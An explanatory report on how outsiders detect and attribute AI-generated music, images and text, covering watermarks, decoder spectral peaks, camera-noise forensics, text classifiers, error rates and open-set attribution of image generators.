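# Tracing AI-Generated Content from Outside: Can Independent Detection Oversee Generative Systems?

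## What does it mean to trace AI-generated content from outside?

Provenance tracing means establishing where a piece of content came from. For generative AI, which produces text, images, music or video on request, it means finding out whether a model made a given item and, if so, which model. The model's developer can often do this most easily, because it can mark and record what its system produces. But many of the people who want to know work elsewhere, such as at streaming services, in newsrooms, at universities, or as volunteers. They are third parties, meaning anyone other than the developer of the model under examination. A company that develops its own models can also be a third party, as Google is when an image came from another developer's model.

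People outside AI companies have several reasons to trace AI-generated content. Srinivasan (2024), in *Detecting AI fingerprints*, a guide published by the Brookings Institution, lists controlling spam and scams, suppressing non-consensual pornography, protecting fairness in admissions and hiring, and keeping AI output out of the training data of later models, which can perform worse when trained on it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that detection lets researchers study the effects of AI-generated content in circulation. Detection is also useful for governance, because if outsiders can work out what content a company's model has put into circulation, they can check on the company without relying on its own reporting.

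### Three questions

Tracing content can mean three different things. Detection is deciding whether AI made it, and attribution is deciding which model made it. Tracing can also mean finding out which user asked for it.

Detection and attribution require different evidence. As Livne, Jevnisek and Avidan (2026) explain in *Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images*, a detector looks for features that generated images share and real ones lack, and visible features of that kind become less reliable as models improve. Attribution can use a residue peculiar to one model, which need not be visible as long as it is stable within one source and differs between sources. Success at one task is therefore little evidence of success at the other. *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing* (2026) measured the two tasks separately on financial-risk text from several language models, and found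 that identifying the exact model became much harder after the passages were paraphrased or rewritten in a different style.

Attribution matters whenever a dispute is about whose model made the content. *Not the Scalar, but Its Evolution* (2026) gives the example of someone who passes off a strong model's images as their own to exaggerate what they can do. Agreeing that AI made the images doesn't settle that dispute. Oversight also needs attribution, because no particular company has to answer a complaint that an unidentified AI system produced a fake.

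An outsider mostly cannot trace a text to a particular user. Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026), in *Watermarking*, point out that even a sound reading of a hidden mark in a text does not establish who submitted, edited or endorsed it. A developer, however, could give each customer a different secret key for the mark and then identify the customer by checking which key fits, as Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) note in *Watermarks Without Verification*. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has said that its text mark carries no identifying information, but no outside test can confirm or refute this. To identify the user, a third party usually needs ordinary investigation or the developer's records.

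Even detection is not always a yes-or-no matter, because a person may write an essay and have a chatbot tidy it. According to Nemecek and colleagues, Anthropic acknowledges that human writing edited by Claude also carries the mark, so the mark shows that the model was involved but not who wrote the text. Some third parties avoid this problem by making a narrower claim. The French streaming service Deezer, for example, reports on tracks that are "fully" AI-generated.

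### Four kinds of evidence

An outsider can look for traces inside the content itself. The outputs of generative models contain statistical regularities, called model fingerprints, that nobody deliberately added. Livne and colleagues compare them to the noise pattern of a camera sensor, which forensic examiners have long used to link photographs to cameras. A careful reader can see other traces, such as stock phrases in an encyclopedia article. None of this requires the developer's cooperation, but the outsider needs samples to learn from. Livne and colleagues trained their classifier on 750 images from each model, and a model's fingerprint is much harder to learn if outsiders cannot collect its outputs.

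Content can sometimes be traced by matching it to a known item. A content fingerprint is a short code computed from one recording or image, used to recognise copies of it. Once a newsroom has established that a picture is synthetic, it can recognise every repost. Whether the developer must cooperate depends on who holds the originals. Fact-checkers can build an archive from cases they have already examined without the developer's help. Srinivasan also describes a more ambitious version, a searchable database of every output from a model, but only the developer is in a position to build it.

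Circumstances are a third kind of evidence, and they too require no cooperation. A photograph may show a tower that is on no map of the city, or an artist may have no history. The Velvet Sundown, a band that released two albums on Spotify in June 2025, is the well-known example in music. Berklee's *The Velvet Sundown* recounts that listeners on Reddit grew suspicious when the songs appeared in their recommendations and they could find almost nothing about the group. The Next Web (2025) found no online trace of the four members named in the band's profile. Then a stranger using the name Andrew Frelon posed as the band on a fake account, which shows how easily someone can tamper with this kind of evidence. The band eventually described itself as "not quite human, not quite machine".

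In the same case, Deezer had already put a warning on the albums that some tracks might be AI-made. According to an AFP report carried by ScienceAlert, the service has a tool for identifying songs from popular generators. Missing biographies gave people a reason to look, but a real and very private band could also lack them, whereas the tool's result was evidence about the sound itself.

Finally, the developer may have planted a signal. A watermark is a hidden pattern that the developer puts into outputs and that a matching detector can read. Content Credentials (also called C2PA, after their standard) are signed metadata recording how a file was made and edited. Both require the developer's cooperation, since the developer has to add the signal. For most watermarks, an outsider also needs the developer's help to read the signal, because the detector relies on a secret key. *Rethinking LLM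 Watermark Detection in Black-Box Settings* (2026) explains that companies keep this key secret because anyone who had it could imitate or remove the watermark.

*If generative AI is the answer, what is the question?* (2025) divides detection methods by whether they need the cooperation of AI developers. It judges that watermarking, which does, can be highly reliable under the right conditions, while methods that work without a watermark adapt to more situations but tend to be less reliable. Finding a watermark is a good reason to believe that a particular company's system was involved, but its absence proves very little, because the text could come from a person, another company's model, or the same model after someone removed the watermark.

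### Recognising a copy and judging a new item

AI tracing mostly cannot work the way a phone identifies a song playing in a café. The phone computes a content fingerprint from the sound and looks it up in a database of known recordings, so the method needs a stored original. Such systems do make errors, but anyone can check a match by playing the two recordings side by side.

A generator, by contrast, produces a new song for each request, so the database holds no original to match. The examiner has to judge whether the song looks more like the things models make or the things people make. Often the only way to check that judgment is against a confession or the developer's logs. Copy matching is also limited, because a match establishes only that two items are the same. If the archive wrongly lists the original as AI-made, every copy matched to it will be wrongly identified as AI-made too.

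*If generative AI is the answer, what is the question?* treats the judgement as a statistical test. The starting assumption is that an item X comes from P_natural, the distribution of natural content, which assigns a likelihood to each photograph or essay that people produce. The alternative is that X comes from P_AI, the distribution of machine-generated content. The examiner computes a score for X and sets a threshold that natural items rarely cross, say 1% of the time, then tries to catch as many AI items as that threshold allows.

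How well this can work depends on how far apart the two distributions are. Delbianco and colleagues cite a bound, proved by Sadasivan and colleagues, that holds for any detector whatever:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + d − d²/2

AUROC is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen AI item a higher score than a randomly chosen human one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The distance between the distributions, d, ranges from 0 when they are identical to 1 when they do not overlap. The best possible detector reaches an AUROC of 0.875 at d = 0.5, but at d = 0.1 it is close to useless, with an AUROC of 0.595.

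Developers could in principle build models that bring d closer to zero, and this is the main theoretical argument against relying on unplanted traces. But the bound does not establish how large d is for any real model. A picture can fool every human viewer and still differ from a photograph in the fine statistics of its pixels, in which case d remains large. Text has fewer places for such traces, and Srinivasan expects detection to do worse on text than on images and audio. A watermark avoids the problem because the developer deliberately makes the two distributions more different.

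### Counting the mistakes

Because the judgement is statistical, it needs error rates, and four terms cover most of what people report. Suppose a service checks 100 songs, of which 20 are AI-generated, and its detector gives these results:

| | AI-generated | Human-made | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 4 | 22 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 76 | 78 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The true positive rate is the share of AI-generated items that the detector flags, here 18 of 20, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of human-made items that it wrongly flags, 4 of 80, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are AI-generated, 18 of 22, or about 82%. The base rate is the share of AI-generated items in the whole collection, which is 20%.

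The false positive rate and precision are easy to confuse. In this example the detector has a 5% false positive rate, yet almost one flagged song in five is human-made. A musician who hears only the 5% figure may wrongly conclude that 95% of the detector's flags are correct. The same detector will have lower precision in collections where AI content is rare, and base rates vary enormously. In July 2026 Paste Magazine's *Over half of new Deezer uploads are AI-generated* reported the company's figure of about 50% for new uploads, whereas the rate among press photographs from the 1990s would be practically zero. Srinivasan doubts that a detector that wrongly flags 1% of human-made items is accurate enough for uses such as education or spam filtering.

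A false match is any wrong link, such as wrongly flagging a song, attributing an output to the wrong model, or treating two different items as copies.

### Who does the tracing, and why not leave it to the developer?

Platforms work at the largest scale. Deezer has detected more than 42 million AI-generated tracks and excluded them from its recommendations, according to Wendel (2026) in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*. In June 2026 it opened a free checker to users of around 20 streaming services. It also licenses the technology to the music industry, according to Terroy (2026) in *Deezer launches free AI music detector for users of major streaming platforms*. An outsider like Deezer can therefore also have a commercial interest in people believing that its detector works.

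Journalists and fact-checkers usually start from a single disputed item. Some also test the developers' own tools. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organisation, found that Google's detector had classed five images shared by politicians as made or edited with AI, although the people who posted them said otherwise. Google then updated the tool. Academic researchers build methods and measure how often they fail.

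Volunteers trace AI-generated text mostly by reading it. 404 Media's *The Editors Protecting Wikipedia from AI Hoaxes* describes how editors formed WikiProject AI Cleanup after noticing unnatural writing in articles. Their guide to the signs of AI writing draws on many thousands of instances, and FlowingData's *Signs of AI writing on Wikipedia* (2025) quotes its warning that human writing can show the same signs, since the models were trained on human writing. The guide therefore tells editors to look for a combination of signs, as The Decoder's *Here's how to spot AI writing according to Wikipedia editors* reports, and not to rely solely on automated detectors.

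Much AI-generated content carries no mark, which gives all these people one reason not to wait for developers to mark everything and publish a reader for the marks. *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (2025) examined 50 widely used image generators and found adequate watermarking in 38% of them. The European Union has since made marking a legal duty for providers, from 2 August 2026 for new systems and from 2 December 2026 for those already on the market. The duty should raise the share of generators with adequate watermarking, but it won't add marks to images already in circulation.

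Coverage is also patchy where marks exist. EBU Spotlight (2026) surveyed the tools available in summer 2026 and found that the detectors from Google, OpenAI, Meta and TikTok each recognised only content from their own company's tools. A journalist with a suspicious image had to try each detector in turn and could still learn nothing. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) states that its checker draws no definitive conclusion when it finds no signal. This separation has begun to change. When Google's detector had its full public release in October, Romero (2026), in *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally*, reported that it would "soon" work on Apple's models too.

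Open-weight models are a harder case because their developers publish the trained model for anyone to download and then have no control over what people generate with it. Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi (2026), in *OpenStamp*, note that users who run such a model themselves can easily switch off an ordinary text watermark. They instead build the watermark into the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. In their tests, it resisted paraphrasing and further training better than earlier attempts. But durability remains an unsolved problem. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites evaluations in which common modifications, such as compressing a model or merging it with another, made watermarks undetectable. Developers also cannot recall unmarked copies that people have already downloaded. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026)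 concludes that broad adoption of watermarking is unlikely.

Developers may also have reasons not to make their output traceable. OpenAI built a text watermark but chose not to release it, explaining in 2024 that at its scale even a low error rate would wrongly flag many texts, and that the burden would fall unevenly on non-native speakers. Those reasons are respectable, but there are also commercial ones. When Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that new Claude models would watermark all their text, the business press reported that users were cancelling subscriptions in protest, as Nemecek and colleagues recount. A company can lose customers by making its output traceable, while a streaming service or a newsroom does not face that risk. The developer may also be the only party able to read its own watermark, so it could misreport what it finds. *Rethinking LLM Watermark Detection in Black-Box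 Settings* argues for an independent verifier partly for this reason.

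## What traces do generative models leave in images, music and text?

An outsider who cannot read a developer's watermark has to rely on unintended traces, whose causes differ by medium. Music generators add faint tones at fixed frequencies, for a reason simple enough to work out by hand. Image generators leave similar patterns for a similar reason, along with others that researchers can measure but cannot yet explain. In text, the trace is in the choice of words, and it seems to come largely from how developers train their models.

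### Music: why a decoder adds tones

*AI-Generated Music Detection and its Challenges* (Afchar, Meseguer-Brocal and Hennequin, 2025) explains that most music generators have two parts. The first, often built like a language model, composes the music as a sequence of compressed codes. The second, the decoder, turns the codes into a waveform, the list of numbers (typically 44,100 or 48,000 per second) that drives a loudspeaker. The tones come from the decoder, so they do not depend on whether the song is a ballad or a techno track.

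There are far fewer codes than numbers in the waveform, so the decoder has to lengthen the sequence. It usually uses several transposed convolution layers, each of which produces k output values for every input value, where k is the layer's stride. Each layer first inserts k − 1 zeros between neighbouring values. It then slides a short list of learned weights, the kernel, along the result and replaces each value with a weighted sum of the values around it.

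An example shows how this creates a tone. Suppose the stride is 2, the kernel has the weights 1 and 3, and the input is a constant 1, 1, 1, 1. Inserting the zeros turns the input into 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0. The kernel then applies the weight 1 at half of the output positions and the weight 3 at the other half, so the output is 1, 3, 1, 3 and so on. In sound, this rapid alternation is a tone. The output would be constant only if the two weights were equal.

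Liu and Liu (2026), in *Tracing Decoder Artifacts for Compact Synthetic Speech Screening*, give the general rule for a constant input of size μ and a stride of s:

y[sm + r] = μG_r, where G_r = Σ_q h[r + qs]

Here h is the kernel, m counts the input values, and r is the position within each group of s outputs. G_r is the sum of every s-th kernel weight, starting from weight r. Unless these sums are all equal, the output repeats every s values and contains a tone.

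*A Fourier Explanation of AI-music Artifacts* (2025), by researchers at Deezer, derives the frequencies of the tones. A Fourier transform rewrites a signal as a sum of pure waves, and the resulting spectrum gives the energy at each frequency. If the signal entering the layer has f values per second, inserting zeros makes its spectrum repeat at every multiple of f. The most important feature of the repeated spectrum is the peak at 0 Hz, which represents the signal's average value. Signals in decoders tend to have a large peak there because the layers add constants and often suppress negative values. Each copy of this peak is a tone at a multiple of f.

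The layer's output has kf values per second, and a signal with that many values can hold frequencies only up to kf/2. The peaks are therefore at

0, f, 2f, …, ⌊k/2⌋f

where ⌊k/2⌋ is k/2 rounded down, so there are ⌊k/2⌋ + 1 of them. With k = 8 and f = 2 kHz, the output has 16,000 values per second and can hold frequencies up to 8 kHz. It has five peaks, at 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 kHz.

A kernel often has only three, five or seven weights. A filter that short can learn to raise or lower broad regions of the spectrum, but it can rarely learn to remove a whole series of narrow peaks. One exception is a kernel as wide as the stride with all its weights equal, which cancels every peak except the one at 0 Hz, but training would have to arrive at that very particular set of weights.

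Decoders stack several such layers, and each layer copies the peaks it receives. Encodec, a decoder that several music generators use, has strides of 8, 5, 4 and 2, which multiply to 320 and give 161 peaks in total. The positions of the peaks depend on the strides, so the pattern works as a fingerprint of the decoder's design.

### Testing the theory, and a detector built on it

The derivation does not involve the training data or the learned weights, so retraining a decoder should not move the peaks. The Deezer researchers tested this by training DAC, another open decoder, four times with the same design. Two runs used the same music collection with different random starting points, and the other two used different collections. All four versions produced peaks at the same frequencies, with only slightly different heights. A developer therefore cannot expect better training data to remove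 the peaks, and two companies using the same decoder design could leave the same peaks, however different their music.

Their detector has four steps:

1. Average the spectrum over the length of the track. Notes come and go while the peaks stay at the same frequencies, so the melody blurs and the peaks remain.
2. Subtract a baseline drawn through the low points of the averaged spectrum. This leaves the height of each frequency above its surroundings.
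3. Keep the band from 5 to 16 kHz, which leaves out much of the melody below and the region above that MP3 compression cuts off.
4. Fit a logistic regression to the heights.

Logistic regression is one of the simplest classifiers. It multiplies each height x_i by a learned weight w_i, adds the results to a constant b, and converts the total into a probability:

p(AI) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + Σ w_i x_i))

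The detector has about 10,000 parameters, and anyone can plot them to see which frequencies affect its verdict. A musician whose song is wrongly flagged can then check whether the alleged peaks are in the recording.

On music passed through open decoders, the detector correctly labelled 99.87% of real tracks and at least 99.68% of the synthetic versions from each decoder. In tests on two commercial generators, Suno and Udio, it caught every song from the versions it had been trained on and correctly labelled 99.97% of real tracks. The Suno and Udio songs had only 16,000 samples per second, so the researchers had to use the band from 1 to 8 kHz instead. A neural network with 20 million parameters had achieved similar scores, though on different real tracks.

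The results on open decoders are the stronger evidence because the comparison controlled for musical content. If the human examples were mostly classical and the AI examples mostly pop, a classifier could score well just by recognising classical music. Afchar and colleagues avoided this by passing each real track through a decoder and training on the original and its reconstruction, stored at the same bitrate. Both versions contain the same song, so only the decoder's traces distinguish them. The trained detector recognised 99.9% of 2,500 snippets from MusicGen, a complete generator that composes from text prompts. The test on Suno and Udio lacked this control. The developers of Suno and Udio also keep their designs secret, so outsiders cannot confirm that transposed convolutions produce the peaks in those songs.

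However, the peaks have persisted in later commercial models. Dugelay, Barand and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection*, trained a detector on songs from Suno v5, and the pattern it learned has peaks at frequencies including about 8 and 11.2 kHz. Their regular spacing can also help an examiner find them. *MUSEBENCH* (2026) applied a second Fourier transform to the spectrum and found that the artifacts stood out far more clearly.

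The choice of frequency band affects what an examiner sees. *How Much AI Is in This Track?* (2026) applied the Deezer procedure to single instruments but kept only frequencies below 5 kHz and smoothed the curves. The narrow peaks were no longer visible, and only broad differences remained. AI guitar, for example, was weaker than real guitar between about 500 and 1,500 Hz and stronger above 2,500 Hz. Such differences may help a detector, but no formula predicts where they should appear, so they are harder to defend as evidence about a disputed song.

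### Images: a decoder's pattern and something more

Images, like sounds, have spectra. Low frequencies describe gradual changes, such as the shading of a sky, and high frequencies describe fine detail. In photographs, energy falls smoothly as frequency rises. Transposed convolutions disturb this decline for the same reason as in sound, because neighbouring pixels pick up different kernel weights. This produces a faint checkerboard in the image and peaks in its spectrum. *Frequency-Domain AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) credits papers from around 2020 by Dzanic and colleagues and Frank and colleagues with tracing these patterns to transposed convolutions.

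That early work dealt mainly with generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older kind of image generator. Most current ones are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step. They usually work on a compressed version of the image, which a decoder then expands into pixels. *Understanding Why Foundation Models Work for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection* (Cozzolino, Poggi and Verdoliva, 2026) reports that the decoder adds peaks similar to those of GANs.

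The patterns have become less obvious and less uniform. *S^2F-Net* (2026) found that diffusion images lacked the clusters of high-frequency energy typical of GANs, and attributed the change to better upsampling and noise modelling. *Spectral Tail Auxiliary Learning for AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) found too much high-frequency energy in some generated images and too little in others. But across several families of generator, it found that energy rose slightly at the very end of the spectrum, where a photograph's would keep falling. The differences between generators can help identify which one made an image. Livne and colleagues found a distinct and stable spectral signature for each of 25 image models.

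A decoder can leave traces even on parts of a picture that nobody meant to change. When someone asks a model to repaint one object in a photograph, the whole photograph usually passes through the model's encoder and decoder. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) found that this erased the camera's noise, including in the background. Copying the original background pixels back restored the noise there exactly and removed the signal that detectors had relied on. A detector that flags a photograph with a repainted face may therefore be responding to changes in the background rather than to the face.

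But decoders cannot explain every trace. Cozzolino and colleagues used a diffusion model to turn 1,000 real photographs partly into noise and then remove the noise. The results looked almost identical to the originals, yet a detector's score rose quickly as they increased the amount of noise. They then made hybrids that combined the coarse structure of one version with the fine detail of the other. The detector mostly classified these hybrids by their coarse structure, so it was not relying mainly on high-frequency peaks.

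The detector was a simple classifier applied to the output of DINOv3, a large general-purpose vision model, and its training fakes came from only one generator, Stable Diffusion 1.4. The strongest version that used DINOv3 without further tuning averaged an AUROC of 0.988 across ten generators. One of the ten was PixelDiT, which works directly on pixels and has no autoencoder (the encoder and decoder pair). Passing real photographs through Stable Diffusion's autoencoder lowered the share classified as real only slightly, from 97.9% to 95.5%.

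The detector may have been responding to reduced variety. Cozzolino and colleagues found that the regenerated images varied less than the originals in their compressed form, which suggests that diffusion models reproduce only part of the variety in real photographs. They cannot fully explain the difference mathematically, and they ran the regeneration experiment on only two versions of Stable Diffusion. This trace is useful to outsiders because it extends across generators and survives ordinary resizing better than fine detail does, but it is much harder to explain to someone who disputes the result.

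### Is it like the noise of a camera?

Researchers borrowed some of their methods for finding these traces from camera forensics, which can identify a camera by its sensor noise. Small manufacturing flaws make each pixel of a sensor record slightly too much or too little light, always by the same proportion. The resulting pattern is stable over time and unique to each sensor.

To extract a camera's pattern, an examiner removes the noise from a photograph I with a filter F and keeps what the filter took out, R = I − F(I). Combining the residuals of several photographs from that camera cancels the scenes and leaves the pattern. The examiner then tests whether the residual of a disputed photograph correlates with that pattern. The usual score, the peak-to-correlation energy, divides the squared correlation at the best alignment by the average squared correlation at other alignments. By convention,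 a score above 60 counts as a match.

*Boon or Bane* (Klier and Baier, 2026) recounts that in 2019 Marra and colleagues applied the procedure for extracting camera sensor patterns to GANs and found a stable, nearly periodic pattern for each one. Unlike a sensor pattern, which can identify one particular phone, a model's pattern can be the same for every copy of that model.

Modern phones have also made the comparison less clear, because their software heavily processes every photograph. *Diagonal Artifacts in Samsung Images* (2025) found that several Samsung models share diagonal patterns, which cause false matches between phones. Loison, Bammey and colleagues (2026), in *A New Hope for PRNU on Modern Smartphones?*, tested 30 recent phones from Google, Samsung and Apple and found that a score threshold of 60 no longer separated the phone that took a photograph from others of the same model.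 For the iPhone 17 Pro Max, the scores of correct and incorrect phones overlapped almost completely.

Subtracting the average score that a photograph received against other phones of the same model and software version improved the results. The remainder was evidence for the individual device. A phone photograph thus carries a hardware pattern beneath a software pattern, and the software pattern is the one that resembles the trace of an image generator.

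Klier and Baier tested whether the standard procedure for matching photos to cameras mistakes AI-generated images for photos. They compared 150 images from ChatGPT 5 and Adobe's Firefly Image 4 with the noise patterns of 22 phones. At the usual threshold, every ChatGPT image falsely matched every phone, and the false match rate for Firefly was 61%. An investigator following this procedure could have wrongly concluded that a suspect's phone had taken an AI-generated image.

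The noise in the AI images and photographs was similar in some respects. Darker areas tended to be noisier in both, which is expected of a camera sensor but not of a generative model. One of the phones, a Huawei P20 Pro, also showed weak periodic patterns like those of diffusion models. But the false matches came from an anomaly in the corner of the AI images, and cropping to the central 512 × 512 pixels eliminated them.

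Genuine matches to a generator were also far stronger than the false ones. The researchers built a reference pattern for each generator and output size from three images. Against these references, other images of the same size from the same generator had median scores of about 60,600 for Firefly and 549,000 for ChatGPT, compared with around 35 for phone photographs. Cropping lowered the genuine scores but left them in the thousands. Images from the same generator at a different size scored no better than phone photographs, so an outsider would need a separate reference for each output size. The sample was small and the phones were several years old, so the exact rates may not hold for current devices. But the result is enough reason not to apply a threshold designed for cameras to images that may not have come from a camera.

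### Text: a trace made of choices

A language model generates text by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), selecting one, and repeating the process. It has no decoder that stretches codes into a signal, and its output consists of the same characters a person would type. The text has no equivalent of the inaudible tones in a song or the invisible noise in a picture, so a detector can use only the choice of tokens.

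*Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) describes three ways to detect AI-written text, one of which is to check how predictable the words are. The tool GLTR runs a passage through a language model and colours each word by how highly the model ranked it. If nearly every word was among the model's top choices, the passage looks suspicious, although a routine letter written by a person can also be very predictable.

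DetectGPT, a method from 2023, instead makes many small changes to a passage x and compares probabilities:

D(x) = log p(x) − average of log p(x′)

D is the log-probability that a language model assigns to a passage minus the average log-probability of slightly altered versions. A model tends to produce wordings to which it assigns high probability, so most small changes make its text less probable and D is clearly positive. For example, if a passage has a log-probability of −120 and its altered versions average −131, D is 11, which suggests that a machine wrote it. If a human passage scores −150 and its altered versions average −149, D is −1. The calculation requires a model's probabilities, so if the developer does not disclose them, an outsider has to use those of another model.

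Current commercial detectors such as Pangram rely mainly on a trained classifier. The company collects many texts labelled as human or AI, and the classifier learns to distinguish them without reconstructing how they were written. Pangram also adds hard-to-classify examples to its training data and has a separate category for AI-assisted text, which is harder to recognise, judging by the title of *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026).

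Detectors check long texts in pieces. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) used Pangram to label successive windows of each book and calculated the share not labelled human-written. The study counted a book as having substantial AI text if that share exceeded 25%. According to a 2026 Reuters Institute article on AI detectors, such a percentage is the proportion of the text that the tool judges to be AI-generated or AI-assisted. Readers can easily mistake a result of 40% for a 40% chance that a machine wrote the whole piece.

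These classifiers work well on ordinary chatbot prose. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tested Pangram and a competitor, GPTZero, on 200 human texts and 200 texts from recent models, and both tools labelled all 400 correctly. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) ran Pangram 4 on 20,100 web pages from a control period, counting any flag as an error, and it flagged two. However, it caught only 70.8% of a set of AI texts in languages other than English, and an open detector caught 36.3%. What a classifier learns about machine style in English evidently only partly carries over to other languages.

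The style seems to come largely from the last stages of training. A developer first trains a base model to continue text of every kind, then trains it further to be helpful and polite, often using human reviewers' preferences. The Reuters Institute reports that Pangram can misjudge text from base models, and that some researchers trace the familiar mannerisms of AI prose to those reviewers. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) supports this explanation. It found that intervening in models as they generated text, without retraining them, made the output harder to detect, and concluded that the detectors may rely partly on style that this later training adds.

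Users can easily avoid stylistic traces by asking the model for a different style. Alexios Mantzarlis, co-founder of the publication Indicator, noticed that Pangram was more likely to miss AI text that rhymed, repeated itself or used archaic language. He then produced 588 AI texts with these features, and Pangram labelled 86% of them human. Because he chose the samples to defeat the tool, this figure does not estimate its ordinary error rate. Asking for a different style of song, however, would not remove the peaks, because the decoder adds them whatever the song is about.

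Text also offers less material per item. A three-minute song has almost eight million values per channel, and a 1,024 × 1,024 image has over a million pixels, so a detector can average out the content and find a very faint regularity. A 500-word article gives it only 500 words to work with, any of which a person might have chosen. Suppose that each word, on average, multiplies the odds of AI authorship by 1.02. After 100 words the odds have grown about sevenfold, which is weak evidence. After 500 words they have grown about 20,000-fold. Real words are not independent, so evidence would accumulate more slowly, but this accumulation explains why detectors do better on long texts than on a social media post.

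### When the trace disappears

Because the peaks in music depend on the decoder's design, a new design can move or remove them. The Deezer detector caught only 39.83% of songs from Udio 32, a version it had not trained on, and *A Fourier Explanation of AI-music Artifacts* suggests that Udio changed its architecture between versions. The larger neural network, which had not trained on that version either, scored 96% on it, so the songs evidently still carried traces that the simpler detector did not measure.

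Developers can change the pattern, intentionally or not. In audio, they can fill the gaps between values by interpolation instead of with zeros, which reduces the peaks. For images, *Frequency-Domain AI-Generated Image Detection* cites work showing that a small change to a GAN's upsampling layer removed the spectral artifacts. The text trace depends heavily on training, so a developer could weaken it without changing the architecture.

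Some new designs leave a different trace that researchers can still predict from theory. CosyVoice2, a speech generator, produces its final waveform by predicting the frequency content of short overlapping frames, rather than by using a transposed convolution. It converts these frames into sound at 24,000 values per second, with a new frame every four values, so anything that stays constant from frame to frame repeats 6,000 times per second. Liu and Liu predicted a peak at 6 kHz for this reason and another at 10 kHz, and found both in 200 recordings.

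They also tested their detector on unfamiliar designs by leaving one of seven speech generators out of its training each time. The equal error rate (the error rate at the threshold where a detector misses synthetic speech as often as it wrongly flags human speech) was 0.014% for one omitted generator and 6.7% for another. An outsider can't know in advance which of these a newly released generator will resemble.

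A detector may also fail without warning. When Afchar and colleagues trained a music detector on one family of decoders and tested it on another, its accuracy on the synthetic tracks often fell almost to zero, far below the 50% or so expected from guessing. It labelled nearly everything real, apparently because it had learned to recognise particular artifacts and to treat any track without them as human. The researchers recommend updating detectors continually, as companies do with antivirus software, but songs from a new generator can still pass as human work until the detector is updated.

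## Can an outsider tell which model made it?

An outsider needs attribution as well as detection to hold a developer to account. Attribution is easier in one respect, because any stable difference between known models, even a trivial one, can be used to tell them apart.

Attribution is harder in other respects. The true source may be missing from the examiner's list of candidate models, or two models may share the component that leaves the trace. A developer may also replace a model soon after outsiders learn to recognise it.

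The vision model DINOv3 works well as the basis of a detector, but less well for identifying which generator made an image. When Livne and colleagues gave its features to a classifier that had to choose among 25 generators, the classifier was right only 44.9% of the time, compared with 91.3% for one given the raw pixels. Such a vision model learns to represent what a picture shows, and mostly loses the fine texture that distinguishes one generator from another.

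### Telling image generators apart

The method that Livne and colleagues propose, Raw-Patch Attribution, is simple:

1. Cut the image into squares of 64 × 64 pixels, letting them overlap at the edges where the image does not divide evenly.
2. Pass each square through a small neural network of about 6 million parameters, which gives every candidate generator a score.
3. Average the scores over all the squares, counting each pixel equally, and name the generator with the highest average.

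A square covering 0.4% of a 1,024 × 1,024 image rarely contains a recognisable object, so the network has to learn texture. It reached 91.9% accuracy with one square, 98.2% with sixteen and 98.9% with all 256.

That last figure comes from DRAGON, a collection of images from 25 generators that were given the same captions and run with their default settings, so a picture's subject could not reveal which generator made it. Accuracy was 95.0% on OpenFake, a collection of images from 27 generators made by many people using different prompts, settings and image sizes. The best earlier method in the comparison, DE-FAKE, scored 62.0% on DRAGON and 57.3% on OpenFake, even though it also uses the text prompt, which an outsider seldom has.

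OpenFake is closer to what a newsroom or platform faces, but both tests were closed-set, meaning every image came from a generator on the list of candidates. About 85% of the mistakes were between members of one model family or neighbouring versions of Stable Diffusion. The method rarely confused unrelated generators, so it identifies the family more reliably than the exact model. Because DRAGON has only one configuration per generator, nobody yet knows how much of the trace would change if a user altered settings such as the number of denoising steps.

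Images in circulation have usually lost some quality, so the researchers trained a second version on clean images and copies they had compressed as JPEGs, blurred or resized. It scored 98.0% on clean images. Its accuracy declined gradually across 15 conditions of compression, blurring, resizing and cropping, and was lowest under heavy blur.

The second version learned to use a coarser trace. When the researchers filtered out the upper half of the frequency range, the original version's accuracy fell to 13.8%, while the second version's was 83.3%. But each test applied only one kind of damage, and an image that has passed through several apps may have undergone all of them.

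Adding new generators takes little computing time. Retraining only the final layer of a network trained on 17 OpenFake generators extended it to ten more in about two minutes. The network then identified images from the new ten with 85.1% accuracy, while its accuracy on the original 17 fell from 95.8% to 93.3%.

Collecting images whose origin is certain takes more work, but the amount needed is still modest. Cutting the training set from 750 images per generator to 75 lowered accuracy on DRAGON by only 2.5 points. An outsider with ordinary access to a service could produce 75 images per generator.

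### When the source is not on the list

A closed-set classifier can only output the name of a generator, so it assigns one to every image, even a real photograph. Open-set attribution adds an "unknown" label. The usual method applies this label when the classifier's confidence in its first choice falls below a threshold τ.

Researchers measure this with the AU-OSCR, the area under the open-set classification rate curve. For each threshold they calculate two shares:

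C(τ) = share of images from known generators that the system accepts and attributes correctly

F(τ) = share of images from unknown generators that the system wrongly accepts

Lowering the threshold τ raises both C and F. Plotting C against F for every threshold gives a curve, and the area under it is the score. A system scores higher when it attributes images from known generators correctly and rejects images from unknown ones. The score cannot exceed the accuracy on known generators, because even a system that rejected every image from an unknown generator would still misattribute some images from known ones.

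Livne and colleagues trained on 17 OpenFake generators, withheld the other ten, and repeated this with five random divisions. The average AU-OSCR was 0.875, against a ceiling of about 0.958. That average covers very different results for individual generators. With the threshold set to accept 95% of images from known sources, the system rejected these shares of images from sources it had never seen:

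| Withheld generator | Correctly rejected as unknown |
|---|---|
| Imagen 4 | 99% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 96% |
| GPT Image 1 | 77% |
| Flux.1 Dev | 49% |
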